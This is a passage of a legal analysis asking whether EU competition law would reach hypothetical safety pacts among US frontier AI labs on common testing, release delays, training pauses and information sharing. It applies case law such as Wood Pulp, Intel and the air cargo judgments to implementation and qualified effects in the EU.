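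Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* concludes that the threshold for jurisdiction is low, which is fair for price-fixing. Huizing reports that Jean-François Bellis, a lawyer for an intervener in *Intel*, said after the 2017 judgment that it should not open the floodgates where the effects of the conduct as a whole were "only indirect". The air cargo judgments go beyond that reading, unless one accepts the Court's view that a predictable price rise is still a direct effect after passing through several independent companies.

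The air cargo judgments are also hard to reconcile with the General Court's view in *InnoLux* that the link with the internal market is too weak once a cartel sells a component to an unrelated buyer outside the EEA. A Chinese computer maker that buys an overpriced panel will presumably raise its prices too, if it can. One difference is that cargo on a plane to Frankfurt is going to Europe, at least initially, whereas a panel sold in China may end up anywhere. Another is that *InnoLux* was about which sales to count, and the General Court decided it under the implementation test. The Commission could therefore rely on the air cargo reasoning in a component case if it could show that enough of the finished products were likely to reach the EEA.

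### Parts of a worldwide scheme

The Commission also argued that it had jurisdiction over inbound cargo because the inbound routes were an integral part of a worldwide cartel. The General Court agreed in 2022, applying the overall-strategy approach from *Intel* to an agreement between competitors, as it had in its 2018 power cables judgment, *Brugg Kabel*.

In air cargo, coordinating surcharges on one route protected the coordination on others, including those within Europe. Freight is usually less urgent than passenger travel, so forwarders can send it on longer journeys with more stops. If the airlines had coordinated surcharges only on direct flights from Hong Kong to Frankfurt, forwarders could have avoided them by sending goods through Dubai. Uniform worldwide surcharges removed that option.

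The airlines objected that an agreement about foreign markets cannot have the object of restricting competition in the EEA. They cited *Javico* (1998), a Court of Justice case about distributing perfumes outside the Community. Rantos answered that the airlines' scheme was not confined to foreign markets, because they wanted the same surcharges everywhere, including in the EEA.

They also argued that each part of a scheme must itself have qualified effects in the EEA and infringe Article 101. Rantos relied on *Sony* (2022), in which the Court of Justice held that each practice within a single and continuous infringement need not be an infringement in its own right. He saw no reason to treat jurisdiction differently. But *Sony* was about what the Commission must tell companies so that they can defend themselves. It did not involve the interests of other states, which are the reason for limiting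 jurisdiction.

The scheme's worldwide scope did not give the Commission worldwide jurisdiction. LATAM, a South American airline group, complained that the decision described a "world-wide cartel". Rantos agreed with the General Court that this was only a finding of fact. The Commission had found no infringement on routes between two airports outside the EEA. A coordinated surcharge on a flight from Santiago to Miami could help explain how the cartel worked, but EU law did not prohibit it. Rantos added that the Commission must still show that conduct abroad is liable to harm competition in the EEA, because otherwise it could become a "competition arbiter" for the rest of the world.

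In Lufthansa's appeal, the Court of Justice did not decide whether the General Court had been right to consider the scheme as a whole. The inbound flights met the qualified effects test by themselves, so an error on that point could not have changed the result. The General Court's reasoning remains usable, though the Court of Justice did not endorse it in this appeal.

National courts can face the same question when customers claim damages. LATAM feared that these courts would treat the Commission's description of a worldwide cartel as binding, but Rantos thought it was for them to decide how much weight to give such findings. In *iiyama v Samsung* (2018), the Court of Appeal in London, which then still applied EU law, considered claims over components that cartel members first sold in Asia and that reached Europe inside finished monitors. It let the claims continue because, after *Intel*,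 it was at least arguable that EU law applied, but it did not finally decide whether it did.

The table sets out the main links with the EU that the courts have considered, with the authority for each.

| Link with the EU | Authority | What the courts accepted | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale to a customer in the EU | *Wood Pulp* (1988) | The seller implements a price agreement there, even without a local office | On the safer reading of *Gencor*, the agreement must determine something about the sale |
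| Sale inside another product | *InnoLux* (2015) | Sales of the finished product can count towards the fine | The cartel had also sold panels directly in the EEA, which established jurisdiction |
| Cost passed on by independent companies | Air cargo (General Court, 2022; Court of Justice, 2026) | A foreseeable rise in import prices can be a qualified effect | The case concerned price-fixing, whose usual consequences are well known |
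| Delayed or cancelled launch | *Intel* (General Court, 2014; Court of Justice, 2017) | Keeping a product off the European market can have an immediate effect | The Court of Justice judged substantiality for the whole strategy and did not rule on implementation |
| Single worldwide scheme | *Intel* (2017); air cargo (General Court, 2022) | The effects of the scheme as a whole can establish jurisdiction over its foreign parts | The parts must share an objective, and the scheme must be liable to harm competition in the EEA |

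## Would a safety pact among US labs be implemented in the EU?

Under *Wood Pulp*, it does not matter that the four hypothetical labs sign their pacts in San Francisco. A court applying the implementation test would ask whether the labs do anything in the EU to carry them out. The labs' most obvious activity there is selling access to their models.

### How the labs sell in Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to European customers through Irish companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* name OpenAI Ireland Ltd, which has its registered office in Dublin, as the provider for anyone living in the EEA or Switzerland. European businesses that buy API access contract with the same company under OpenAI's *Business Terms*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* and *Commercial Terms of Service* name Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider for European consumers and businesses. Irish law governs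 the business contracts, and disputes over them go to an arbitrator in Dublin.

Some businesses instead reach a model through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Anthropic (2024) again made Anthropic Ireland the contracting party for EEA customers in its commercial terms for Bedrock, so a German bank that used one of its models through Amazon still had a contract with the lab. Other Europeans use a model without dealing with the lab, because Anthropic lets business customers build it into products for their own users. Those customers may not resell the service itself without Anthropic's approval.

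If all four hypothetical labs sell in these ways, the US parent companies sign the pacts but their Irish subsidiaries make the sales. The EU's courts presume that a parent controls a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all the shares, and the Commission can then attribute the subsidiary's sales to the parent, as in *Dyestuffs*. The labs' contracts with customers don't determine which companies belong to the same undertaking, even though Anthropic's consumer terms exclude its affiliates from the contract, while OpenAI Ireland enters into OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) on behalf of its affiliates as well as itself.

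The Irish companies are useful evidence of business in the EU, but the Commission could show implementation without them. OpenAI already serves British consumers without a local seller, through contracts with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco. If it served French consumers the same way, it would be in the same position as a pulp producer with no European office in *Wood Pulp*, where the European Court of Justice held that direct sales were enough for implementation.

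Implementation in the EU is less clear if a cloud provider sells the model in its own name, because the lab then has no contract with the user. Advocate General Wahl (2016), in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission*, thought that indirect sales could sometimes count as implementation. One factor he mentioned was whether the cartel member had corporate or structural links with the company that built the cartelised product into its own. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, but Wahl did not explain how close the links had to be. The Commission would not need to settle this for a lab that also sells directly, because in *InnoLux* direct sales of panels were enough for jurisdiction over the whole cartel.

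The labs' sales in Europe are therefore easy to prove but harder to connect with a pact. On the safer reading of *Gencor*, a sale implements an agreement only if the agreement determines something about that sale. The labs would keep selling subscriptions in Lyon under any of the four pacts, so those sales alone do little to prove that a pact is implemented in the EU.

### Common-testing pact

While the pact is in force, every new frontier model the labs sell in Europe has been through the agreed tests. The Commission could argue that each sale implements the pact, just as each sale of pulp at an agreed price implemented the producers' agreement.

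The Phoebus cartel helps to test this argument. In the 1920s its members, the world's leading light bulb makers, agreed that household bulbs should last only about 1,000 hours. This limit was built into the filament, so it affected what customers got, and the makers carried out the agreement each time they sold a bulb. If they had agreed only to send every new type of bulb to the same laboratory before putting it on sale, customers might have bought exactly the same bulbs as they would have without the agreement, and the makers would have done all they had promised before any bulb reached a shop.

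The common-testing pact looks more like the agreement about the laboratory. A lab complies by giving the evaluators access, probably from California, and each lab still sets its own price and safeguards and decides whether to release its model. On this view, the testing is a fact about how the model was made, like where a mill bleached its pulp.

But the pact also bars a lab from releasing a new model anywhere until the evaluators have run their tests. If a model is otherwise ready and the tests take three weeks, the pact determines the first day a hospital in Lyon can buy it. The supply date is part of the sale, just as the quantity is. This argument fails if the evaluators can finish while the lab is still making its own final checks, because the pact then causes no delay.

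Publication of the results is a weaker basis for finding that the pact is implemented in the EU. The labs agreed to publish them, and European customers can read them, but if posting a report online were enough, the labs would be implementing the pact in every country with internet access.

Wahl's version of the test requires an essential element of the anticompetitive conduct to take place in the EU. Which element is essential depends on the Commission's complaint. If the Commission objects that the labs have stopped racing one another to release, the essential element is the delay before a European launch. If it objects instead that they have all chosen the same evaluators and shut out a competing testing firm, the essential element is that choice, which the labs made in the United States.

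### Release-delay pact

A lab that finishes a model but withholds it from European customers because of the pact acts much like Lenovo did in 2006. The General Court considered that Lenovo implemented its deal with Intel in the EEA by not selling two notebook models there. Both arrangements apply worldwide, not specifically to Europe, but the differences between them mostly favour the Commission.

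Wahl objected that the General Court had relied on the conduct of a customer, Lenovo, in an Article 102 case against Intel alone. That objection does not apply under Article 101, because every lab that holds back a model is a party to the pact. Wahl also stressed that the case was about the market for processors, whereas Lenovo had held back notebooks. The labs, by contrast, would be withholding the product they compete to sell.

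The pact involves no payments, but Article 101 does not require them. In return for its restraint, each lab gets the benefit of the same restraint from three competitors. But Intel's payments helped to show why Lenovo's notebooks never appeared. A lab might say it would have held its model back anyway because its own staff considered the safeguards too weak. If its internal documents supported this, the Commission would find it harder to show that the lab was carrying out the pact rather than its own policy.

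Lenovo's notebooks were also specific products with sales forecasts. The pact covers any model above the capability threshold, including models that no lab has begun to train. If no lab finishes such a model within the twelve months, the labs will have nothing to withhold. The Commission could reply that the General Court looked at where Intel and Lenovo intended the restriction to apply, and that Wahl used similar wording for agreements under Article 101. But the pulp producers had sold at the prices they agreed, so *Wood Pulp* does not show that an intention to implement is enough.

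The Lenovo deal involved a single customer, while the pact covers four large suppliers, but this changes only the size of the effect.

The labs' best defence is that keeping a model unused on an American server is not conduct in Europe. The General Court's contrary view has limited weight, since the European Court of Justice did not review it in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017).

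The Commission may be able to avoid the problem by finding a positive act in the EU. If a US parent orders its Dublin subsidiary not to offer a finished model, the order resembles the telexes that ICI sent to its subsidiaries in *Dyestuffs*. But a lab may not need to give such an order if its staff in California make a new model available in every country at once.

The pact also affects sales after the wait is over. A lab may release its model only with safeguards that meet the agreed standard, so those safeguards become part of what the customer buys, as the short life of the Phoebus bulbs did. If the standard requires a model to refuse requests for help with making a virus more infectious, the model sold in the EU will refuse them too. Selling that model implements the pact in the EU, without any need to argue about whether an omission, such as not selling a model, counts as implementation.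 To rely on such sales, however, the Commission would have to treat the safety standard as part of the restriction, and it would probably rather object to the delay.

### Training-pause pact

The labs carry out this pact by leaving chips in American data centres idle or using them for other work, and they sell nothing under it.

The Commission could compare the pause to a cut in output by Finnish pulp mills, because training is how a lab produces its next model. After *Gencor*, the mills' location would not exempt them from EU competition law. By pausing together, the four labs ensure that they will later offer Europeans weaker models than they otherwise would have. The Commission could add that if EU law applied to the release-delay pact but not to this one, labs could avoid it by agreeing not to train the models they did not want to release.

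A pact to pause training differs from an agreement to cut pulp output because it does not restrict sales in the EU. A mill that cuts its output ships fewer tonnes to Hamburg, whereas a lab that pauses training can sell as many subscriptions as before, at any price, and can release any model it has already trained. Lenovo's case does not help the Commission either, because Lenovo had notebooks to withhold, whereas the labs have not yet made the model that Europeans are missing. If EU subscribers notice a year later that progress has been slow, that is a consequence of the pause in the US, not implementation of the pact in the EU.

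A court that called this consequence "implementation" would in practice be applying an effects test without that test's limits. The argument about evasion has also been much weaker since 2017, because the Commission can now rely on effects where it cannot prove implementation.

The answer would change if the labs did some of their training in the EU. A lab that complied by leaving chips idle in Sweden, or by telling researchers in its Paris office to shelve a large training run, would be implementing the pact in the EU.

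### Information-sharing pact

The labs can perform this pact entirely from California, because it only requires them to share certain information with one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a similar information-sharing agreement, which they signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* states that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and capabilities of concern include helping to develop biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer and more secure.

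If one lab warns another about a jailbreak and the second lab blocks it, the second lab's European customers get the corrected model. But the pact requires only the warning. The second lab decides for itself how to respond, so selling the corrected model does not carry out any promise to the first.

An exchange of prices would be different. One of the Commission's charges in *Wood Pulp* was that Finncell, the Finnish sales organisation, had exchanged data on individual prices with other producers through a centre run by a Swiss trust company. The Court did not discuss separately where the producers had implemented that exchange, but the link with European sales is easy to see, because a seller who knows a competitor's price can use it to set its own. In *Anic* (1999) the Court of Justice held that companies which coordinate with competitors and remain active on the market are presumed to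 take account of the information they have exchanged. That presumption makes sense for prices and release dates, which the pact excludes, but much less sense for information about a jailbreak.

Reports on dangerous capabilities carry more risk. A lab that warns its competitors that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen also reveals that it has an advanced model nearly ready. The others might then bring forward or postpone their European launches, and the Commission could argue that the exchange led to this conduct on the European market.

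Some of the information exchange could also take place in the EU. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt tells a lab's Irish subsidiary about an attack on the lab's model. If staff in Dublin then warn the other labs, they carry out the pact there, since passing on information is all the labs promised to do. The link to the EU is weaker if the Dublin staff only inform head office, which decides in California what to share.

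Reports to governments do not link a pact to the EU in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a public authority about a new capability or preliminary test results. A lab might well give such a briefing in Brussels, but because the briefing is voluntary, the lab would not be carrying out an agreement with its competitors.

### Withholding models from Europe alone

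None of the four pacts mentions Europe. Suppose the labs amend the release-delay pact so that they must wait for the evaluators' confirmation before releasing new models in the EU, but not elsewhere. The labs might want this if they thought early release carried a greater regulatory risk in Europe.

The amendment would make implementation easier to prove. A lab can hold a model back worldwide without doing anything in Europe, but if it releases the model everywhere except Europe, it has to identify European customers and turn them away. Anthropic already requires business customers to comply with its policy on supported countries and regions. A lab could take the EU off such a list for its new model and have its Irish subsidiary enforce the list against a customer in Lyon. That would be conduct in the EU intended to carry out the pact.

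The argument from *Besix* about where a company performs a promise not to do something would also be stronger, because the EU is the only place where the labs could perform a promise not to sell there.

Even if the labs agreed to leave the EU market completely, they would have to act there to withdraw. Anthropic must give business customers 30 days' notice to end a contract without a specific reason, and OpenAI promises European consumers at least 30 days' notice of changes that would materially harm them. The Commission could rely on the steps the labs took to withdraw as implementation, even though, on Lowe's reading of *Wood Pulp*, their absence from the market after the contracts ended would not qualify.

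### Working through the Frontier Model Forum

The labs might prefer to make their pact through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices and supports research and information sharing. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

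Formally, the Forum resembles KEA, the non-profit American pulp association that won its case because it had played no separate role in implementing its members' price agreements. If labs agreed at a Forum meeting to delay releases, and the Forum only published the pact as a recommendation, the Forum could rely on the same reasoning, but the labs, like KEA's members, could not.

The Forum would be more active if it chose the evaluators, confirmed that models met the safety standard or reported labs that broke the pact. A lab would then need the Forum's approval before it could launch in Lyon. That looks like a separate role in implementing the pact, even if Forum staff did all the work in the United States. The Court did not say in *Wood Pulp* whether an association must play that role inside the common market.

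The Frontier Model Forum has done more to support information sharing than host meetings. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies would share. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum had established the sharing mechanism. If Forum staff also pass reports from one lab to another, the Forum itself carries out the agreed activity, unlike KEA, whose members sold the pulp themselves. But unless some of that exchange takes place in Europe, the Forum's involvement does not amount to implementation there.

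Industry bodies can also rely less on KEA as a precedent than they could in 1988. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015) the Court of Justice upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and supplied data for cartels in plastics additives, although it sold none of the products. The judgment concerned whether a facilitator can infringe Article 101, not jurisdiction, but it means that having nothing to sell is not a complete defence for an industry body.

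### Verdicts

The verdicts below address only whether a pact would be implemented in the EU. Even without implementation there, a pact may come under EU law because of its effects. Implementation does not by itself make a pact unlawful. High confidence means a contrary ruling would be surprising, and low confidence means a court could easily rule the other way.

| Pact | Implemented in the EU? | Confidence | What could change the answer |
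|---|---|---|---|
| Common-testing pact | Probably, if the tests hold up a European launch | Low | Tests that finish before the model is otherwise ready |
| Release-delay pact | Yes, once a lab withholds a finished model | Fairly high | A Court of Justice ruling that not selling a product is an effect rather than conduct |
| Training-pause pact | No | Fairly high | Training or research in the EU that a lab stops because of the pact |
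| Information-sharing pact | Probably not | Moderate | Reports sent from Dublin, or reports that reveal launch plans |
| Release-delay pact for Europe alone | Yes | High | Little, as long as the labs turn European customers away |
| Release-delay pact made through the Forum | Yes for the labs; probably not for the Forum if it only hosts meetings and makes recommendations | Fairly high for the labs, moderate for the Forum | A Forum that approves models or polices its members |

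## Would a safety pact have qualified effects in the EU?

The qualified effects test matters most for the training-pause and information-sharing pacts, which the labs probably would not implement in the EU.

### The effect must be on competition

In *Intel*, the Court of Justice of the European Union described the qualified effects test as covering conduct with "anticompetitive effects liable to have an impact on the EU market". The Commission must therefore identify a change in how companies compete for European customers, such as a higher price, less choice, lower quality or slower innovation. Any serious agreement among frontier labs would have some effect in Europe, but an effect unrelated to competition would not give the Commission jurisdiction, even if it were as large as preventing a cyberattack on a hospital in Ghent.

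None of the four pacts fixes a price, so the Commission would rely mainly on effects on choice, quality and innovation. Slower innovation often leads to lower quality and less choice. A lab with less reason to hurry innovates more slowly, so its next model is worse or later than it would have been, and a hospital in Lyon that wants the better model cannot buy it. A delay could also keep prices higher for longer, if labs tend to cut the price of an old model when a better one appears.

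A pact's safety benefits do not remove the EU's jurisdiction. Suppose the release-delay pact keeps a model off the market for four months, and in that time its developer fixes a flaw that would have helped criminals empty bank accounts. Europeans may well be better off, but they still had less choice for four months. Whether the benefit justifies that loss is a question of legality, not jurisdiction. Likewise, the Commission would not gain jurisdiction under Article 101 just because it believed a pact had made the world more dangerous by putting less careful developers in the lead.

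Safety is harder to set aside when customers pay for it, because it is then part of the model's quality. A bank, for example, may choose a model because it resists attacks. The labs could then argue that a pact that makes every model safer has no anticompetitive effect. This argument is probably premature for a pact that also delays models, because in Lufthansa's appeal the Court did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without the agreement to establish jurisdiction. The argument is much stronger for the information-sharing pact, under which the models may become safer and little else changes.

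### Would the labs foresee an effect in Europe?

Labs usually release a new model in most of the countries they serve at about the same time, so a decision to hold one back affects Europe even if nobody mentions Europe. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A pact between competitors to withhold a model would reach European customers in the same way, even though this suspension came from a government order.

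A lab could argue that a particular model might have reached Europe late or not at all. Google, for example, opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after it had done so in the United States and the United Kingdom. Intel made a similar argument about Lenovo's postponed notebooks, but the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that planned sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were enough to show "at least potential effects" in the EEA. A lab that already sells subscriptions through Dublin would need evidence that it had meant to leave Europe out of the release.

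The labs must also be able to foresee that the pact will apply to a model. In *Intel*, the Court referred to "probable effects" when it explained foreseeability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, all made by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and the longest wait between two records was about three and a half months. Labs that signed a twelve-month release-delay pact with a threshold near the current record should therefore expect it to apply to several models. If they set the threshold so high that nobody expected to reach it within the year, an effect would be possible but not probable.

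The labs' own statements could settle whether a pact's effects were foreseeable. If they announce a training pause as a way to slow AI progress, they have predicted its main effect on competition. To show that the pause makes people safer, they also need to show that it slows something down, so they cannot easily claim that slower progress was unforeseeable. The common-testing pact is easier to defend on this point because its purpose is to find dangerous capabilities, and any delay is a side effect. Even so, labs that agree not to release a model before a test is finished can foresee that testing will sometimes delay a release.

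### From a paused training run to a customer in Lyon

For a finished model, the effect is immediate in every sense. The lab could sell the model to the hospital in Lyon tomorrow but does not because of the release-delay pact. The common-testing pact has the same effect if an otherwise ready model has to wait for the evaluators. Both delays resemble the postponement of Lenovo's notebooks.

The training-pause pact affects European customers through more steps. Suppose a lab would have started a large training run on 1 January and sold the model in Europe from 1 September. The pact lasts from January to the end of June, so the run starts on 1 July and the model goes on sale the following March. European customers lose nothing until September, two months after the pact has expired, and then go six months without a model they would otherwise have had.

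An eight-month wait is much shorter than the "medium term" of about two years that the General Court accepted in *Gencor*. But the court accepted that delay because the merger would have changed the structure of the market immediately and for a long time. The Commission could argue that the pause also affects competition immediately, because four labs that were competing to train the next model would stop on the day they signed. Customers would only notice the effect later, when the model did not appear.

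The labs could answer with paragraph 94 of the same judgment, where the General Court found that the duopoly's dominance would not depend on what the companies later chose to do. By contrast, a training pause deprives European customers of a model only if the training run would have succeeded and the lab would then have considered the model safe enough and chosen to sell it instead of keeping it for its own researchers. A lab may withhold a finished model. On 30 November 2026, for example, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If a lab would have withheld the model in September anyway, the training pause did not deprive anyone of it that month.

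The air cargo judgments favour the Commission on this point. There, the causal chain ran through independent freight forwarders and shippers, whose predictable pricing decisions did not break it. A lab that has paid for a large training run also has an obvious reason to sell the resulting model. The thirteen records on Epoch's index suggest that labs regularly do so, although the index covers only released models and so cannot show how many finished models labs did not release.

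A court would probably find the effect immediate, because each step is what a commercial lab would normally do. However, no EU court has had to decide whether an effect is immediate if it begins only after a temporary agreement has ended.

### How many Europeans use the labs' models?

The best public data on EU user numbers come from disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines to publish them. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. The Act's strictest tier applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that tier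 on 31 August.

The figure covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU user base. They were writing about an earlier figure of 159.1 million, and the number of search users has grown since then. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything other than the DSA, but the Commission could ask for more suitable data in an investigation.

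Chatbots' market shares vary widely depending on what is counted. Statcounter, a web analytics company, counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. On that measure, ChatGPT had 80.48% of the world market in September 2026, Google's Gemini 10.91% and Anthropic's Claude 0.95% (Belfiore, 2026, *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*). Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) instead counts visits to the websites of the seven largest assistants, and gives ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7% for October. Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, estimated ChatGPT's share for May at about 46.4% (Mouhsine, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share falls below 50% for the first time*).

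These figures are worldwide, and European shares can differ. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot had 11% of the European market but 4.5% worldwide, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT Crushes Other Chatbots (in Market Share)*. The difference may be small for ChatGPT, which has roughly 80% of European chatbot traffic according to Adapt Worldwide's *AI Model Usage in Europe 2025-2026* (2026).

None of these measures shows what businesses pay for. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites an estimate that Claude had 42% of the market for coding tools in 2025, twice OpenAI's share, while Claude has a very small share on Statcounter's measure. About 20% of EU businesses use AI, according to Adapt Worldwide, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

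The uncertainty matters less for jurisdiction than it seems. By Momentic's count, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 93% of visits to the seven assistants. In *Gencor*, the two members of the feared duopoly would have had at most 65% of sales in western Europe between them. If the hypothetical labs were about as important as these three, their pact would reach enough customers to have a substantial effect. How much each customer would lose is a separate question that depends partly on what else they could use.

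### Mistral and the Chinese alternatives

Mistral, the best-known European developer, is some way behind the leading developers in capability. Its Medium 3.5 model, released in April 2026, scores 142.5 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as a model OpenAI released in December 2024. Chinese developers are much closer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, about five points below Claude Fable 5, which then held the record with 162.5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 in August.

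Mistral and several Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A pact among US labs cannot take those models off the European market. In January 2026 Küsters and Kullas concluded that competition between model developers had become much stronger than they had expected two years earlier, partly because of open-weight models. They warned, however, that the improvement could be fragile.

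Customers do not always use these alternatives. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. Closed models accounted for 80% of usage there although they cost six times as much on average, and users often stayed with them even when an open model was both cheaper and better. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world market, and its users may not be typical.

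Both sides could use this evidence. The Commission would argue that customers who don't switch cannot escape the effects of a pact. The labs would argue that customers who overlook a better open model will hardly notice if ChatGPT is slightly worse than it might have been. The Commission's argument is stronger for long delays, and the labs' is stronger for short ones.

### What a delay costs

The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a delay postpones all later gains by its full length, a six-week delay would leave the highest score about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52) lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-month delay would leave it 7 points lower.

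For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it took the record in November 2026, five points more than the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. A six-week delay would therefore amount to losing about a third of that margin, and a six-month delay would amount to losing more than all of it. No court has used this margin as a legal threshold.

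Progress was faster than the trend in the second half of 2026. Between 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 appeared, and 9 November, the record rose by about 11.5 points, a rate of nearly 28 points a year. The table shows the loss at both rates.

| Delay | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at the pace of June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Six months | 7 | 14 |
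| Twelve months | 14 | 28 |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that the labs do not make up any lost time, and that they release each model in Europe as soon as it is ready. It also assumes that nobody outside the pact fills the gap and that a point is worth the same to customers at every level of the index.

Some of these assumptions probably exaggerate the loss. The training-pause pact lets the labs look for better training methods and train new models no larger than their largest so far. They could use what they learn when the pause ends. Developers outside the pact would also keep improving. If the four labs made no progress and a competitor five points behind them gained 14 points a year, it would catch up in a little over four months. Customers willing to switch would lose nothing more after that, so they would lose five points over a six-month pause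 instead of seven. But the summer's gap of five points may have widened by November, when the American record had reached 174.

Small losses are also hard to measure. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a loss of 1.6 points is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model's score. A six-week delay could still be harmful, but the Commission would need better evidence than the index to prove that its effect is substantial.

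Anthropic has provided a real example of a delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continues. On the simple calculation, a six-week delay means a loss of 1.6 points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller loss in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It estimated from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is about a tenth of a point at 14 points a year.

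Labs defending a pact would certainly cite that estimate, but it concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas the Commission would ask which products European customers could buy. More importantly, Anthropic is acting alone, so Article 101 does not apply, and customers who dislike waiting can go to OpenAI or Google. Those competitors also give Anthropic a strong reason to make up the lost weeks. A pact among all the leading labs would remove much of that pressure. The estimate does show that the length of a pause can be a very poor guide to the progress lost, so the Commission should not assume that the two are proportional.

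### The case against each pact

The labs can argue that the EU lacks jurisdiction over the information-sharing pact because nothing in it makes a model more expensive, later or worse. In air cargo, the Commission relied on experience showing that price-fixing raises prices, but there is no similar experience of companies harming their customers by warning one another about attacks. The Commission could reply that a lab has less reason to look for weaknesses if it must share every discovery with its competitors, who can then offer equally secure models without doing the work. This concern is sound in theory, but in practice a lab would still want to protect its own customers, and any loss of effort would be difficult to detect, let alone foresee. The pact therefore probably has no qualified effects unless the reports reveal launch plans.

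The common-testing pact may delay models, but only briefly. If the tests hold up each release by three weeks, the models on sale in Europe will be about 0.8 points behind where they would have been, and that gap will not grow with each release. The labs could add that they would have tested their models in some form anyway. The Commission would answer that the delay affects every new frontier model from four major suppliers for two years, and that the General Court took an infringement's duration into account in air cargo. Three weeks is still probably too short a delay to have qualified effects, but that would change if the shared evaluators became a bottleneck and models queued for months.

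The same pact could also affect the market for model testing. If the four labs all agreed to use an American testing company, a competitor in Paris that had hoped to work for them would lose some of its most important potential customers at once. The Commission could base jurisdiction on that loss without showing that the pact delayed any model. It would need evidence about which companies compete to test frontier models in Europe and how much of their business depends on the four labs.

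The labs' position is weaker under the release-delay pact, since a finished model is missing from the market. They would stress that every existing model stays on sale, that a lab can end the wait by meeting the safety standard, and that it might have withheld the model without the pact. They could also argue that the loss disappears quickly, because labs may keep training during the twelve months and European customers can catch up with the frontier in one step once the evaluators approve a model. These are good reasons to ask how long a wait lasted. The effect may be trivial if a lab passes within two weeks, but if the pact keeps several labs' best models off the market for six months, customers lose about seven points during that time, and the lost choice is hard to call insubstantial.

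The training-pause pact starts to affect customers later, but its effect may last much longer because the labs have no finished models in reserve. If they never make up the lost time, every later model arrives six months late, including models they begin years after the pact expires. That would bring the pause closer to the "lasting" change in *Gencor* than its short duration suggests.

The labs would dispute that assumption. Chips left idle for six months do not wear out much, researchers continue to learn, and the first training run after the pause may be larger than the one the lab had planned. A judge would have to compare a model that was never built with one built later, and decide whether the difference to the European market was substantial. In *Intel*, by contrast, the courts knew which notebooks were missing from the market and how many Lenovo had hoped to sell. This difficulty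 is the most serious objection to jurisdiction over the pause, more serious than the fact that the training takes place in America.

The Commission should probably still win if the labs expected the pause to delay frontier AI development by months. It does not have to prove actual effects, and companies this important rarely agree to stop work they believe makes no difference. But the argument depends on predictions at every step, and a court could reasonably find them too speculative.

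### One plan or several agreements?

The Commission has another argument if the labs sign more than one pact. Suppose they adopt all four in the same month as a plan to control the pace of frontier AI development. The information-sharing pact helps each lab check whether the others are complying. The common tests supply the evidence that the release-delay pact requires, and the training pause prevents labs from stockpiling withheld models. Under the overall-strategy approach from *Intel*, the Commission could assess whether the plan as a whole has a substantial effect in Europe, without proving that each pact does.

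This reply would help most with the two weakest cases. Three weeks of testing may have an insubstantial effect alone, but it would count as part of a scheme that also involves withholding finished models. The information-sharing pact could come under EU law if it served to monitor that scheme, even though the warnings it requires do not harm customers. The Commission could rely on the effects of the release-delay pact to cover the training pause, and would not have to prove how good an untrained model would have been.

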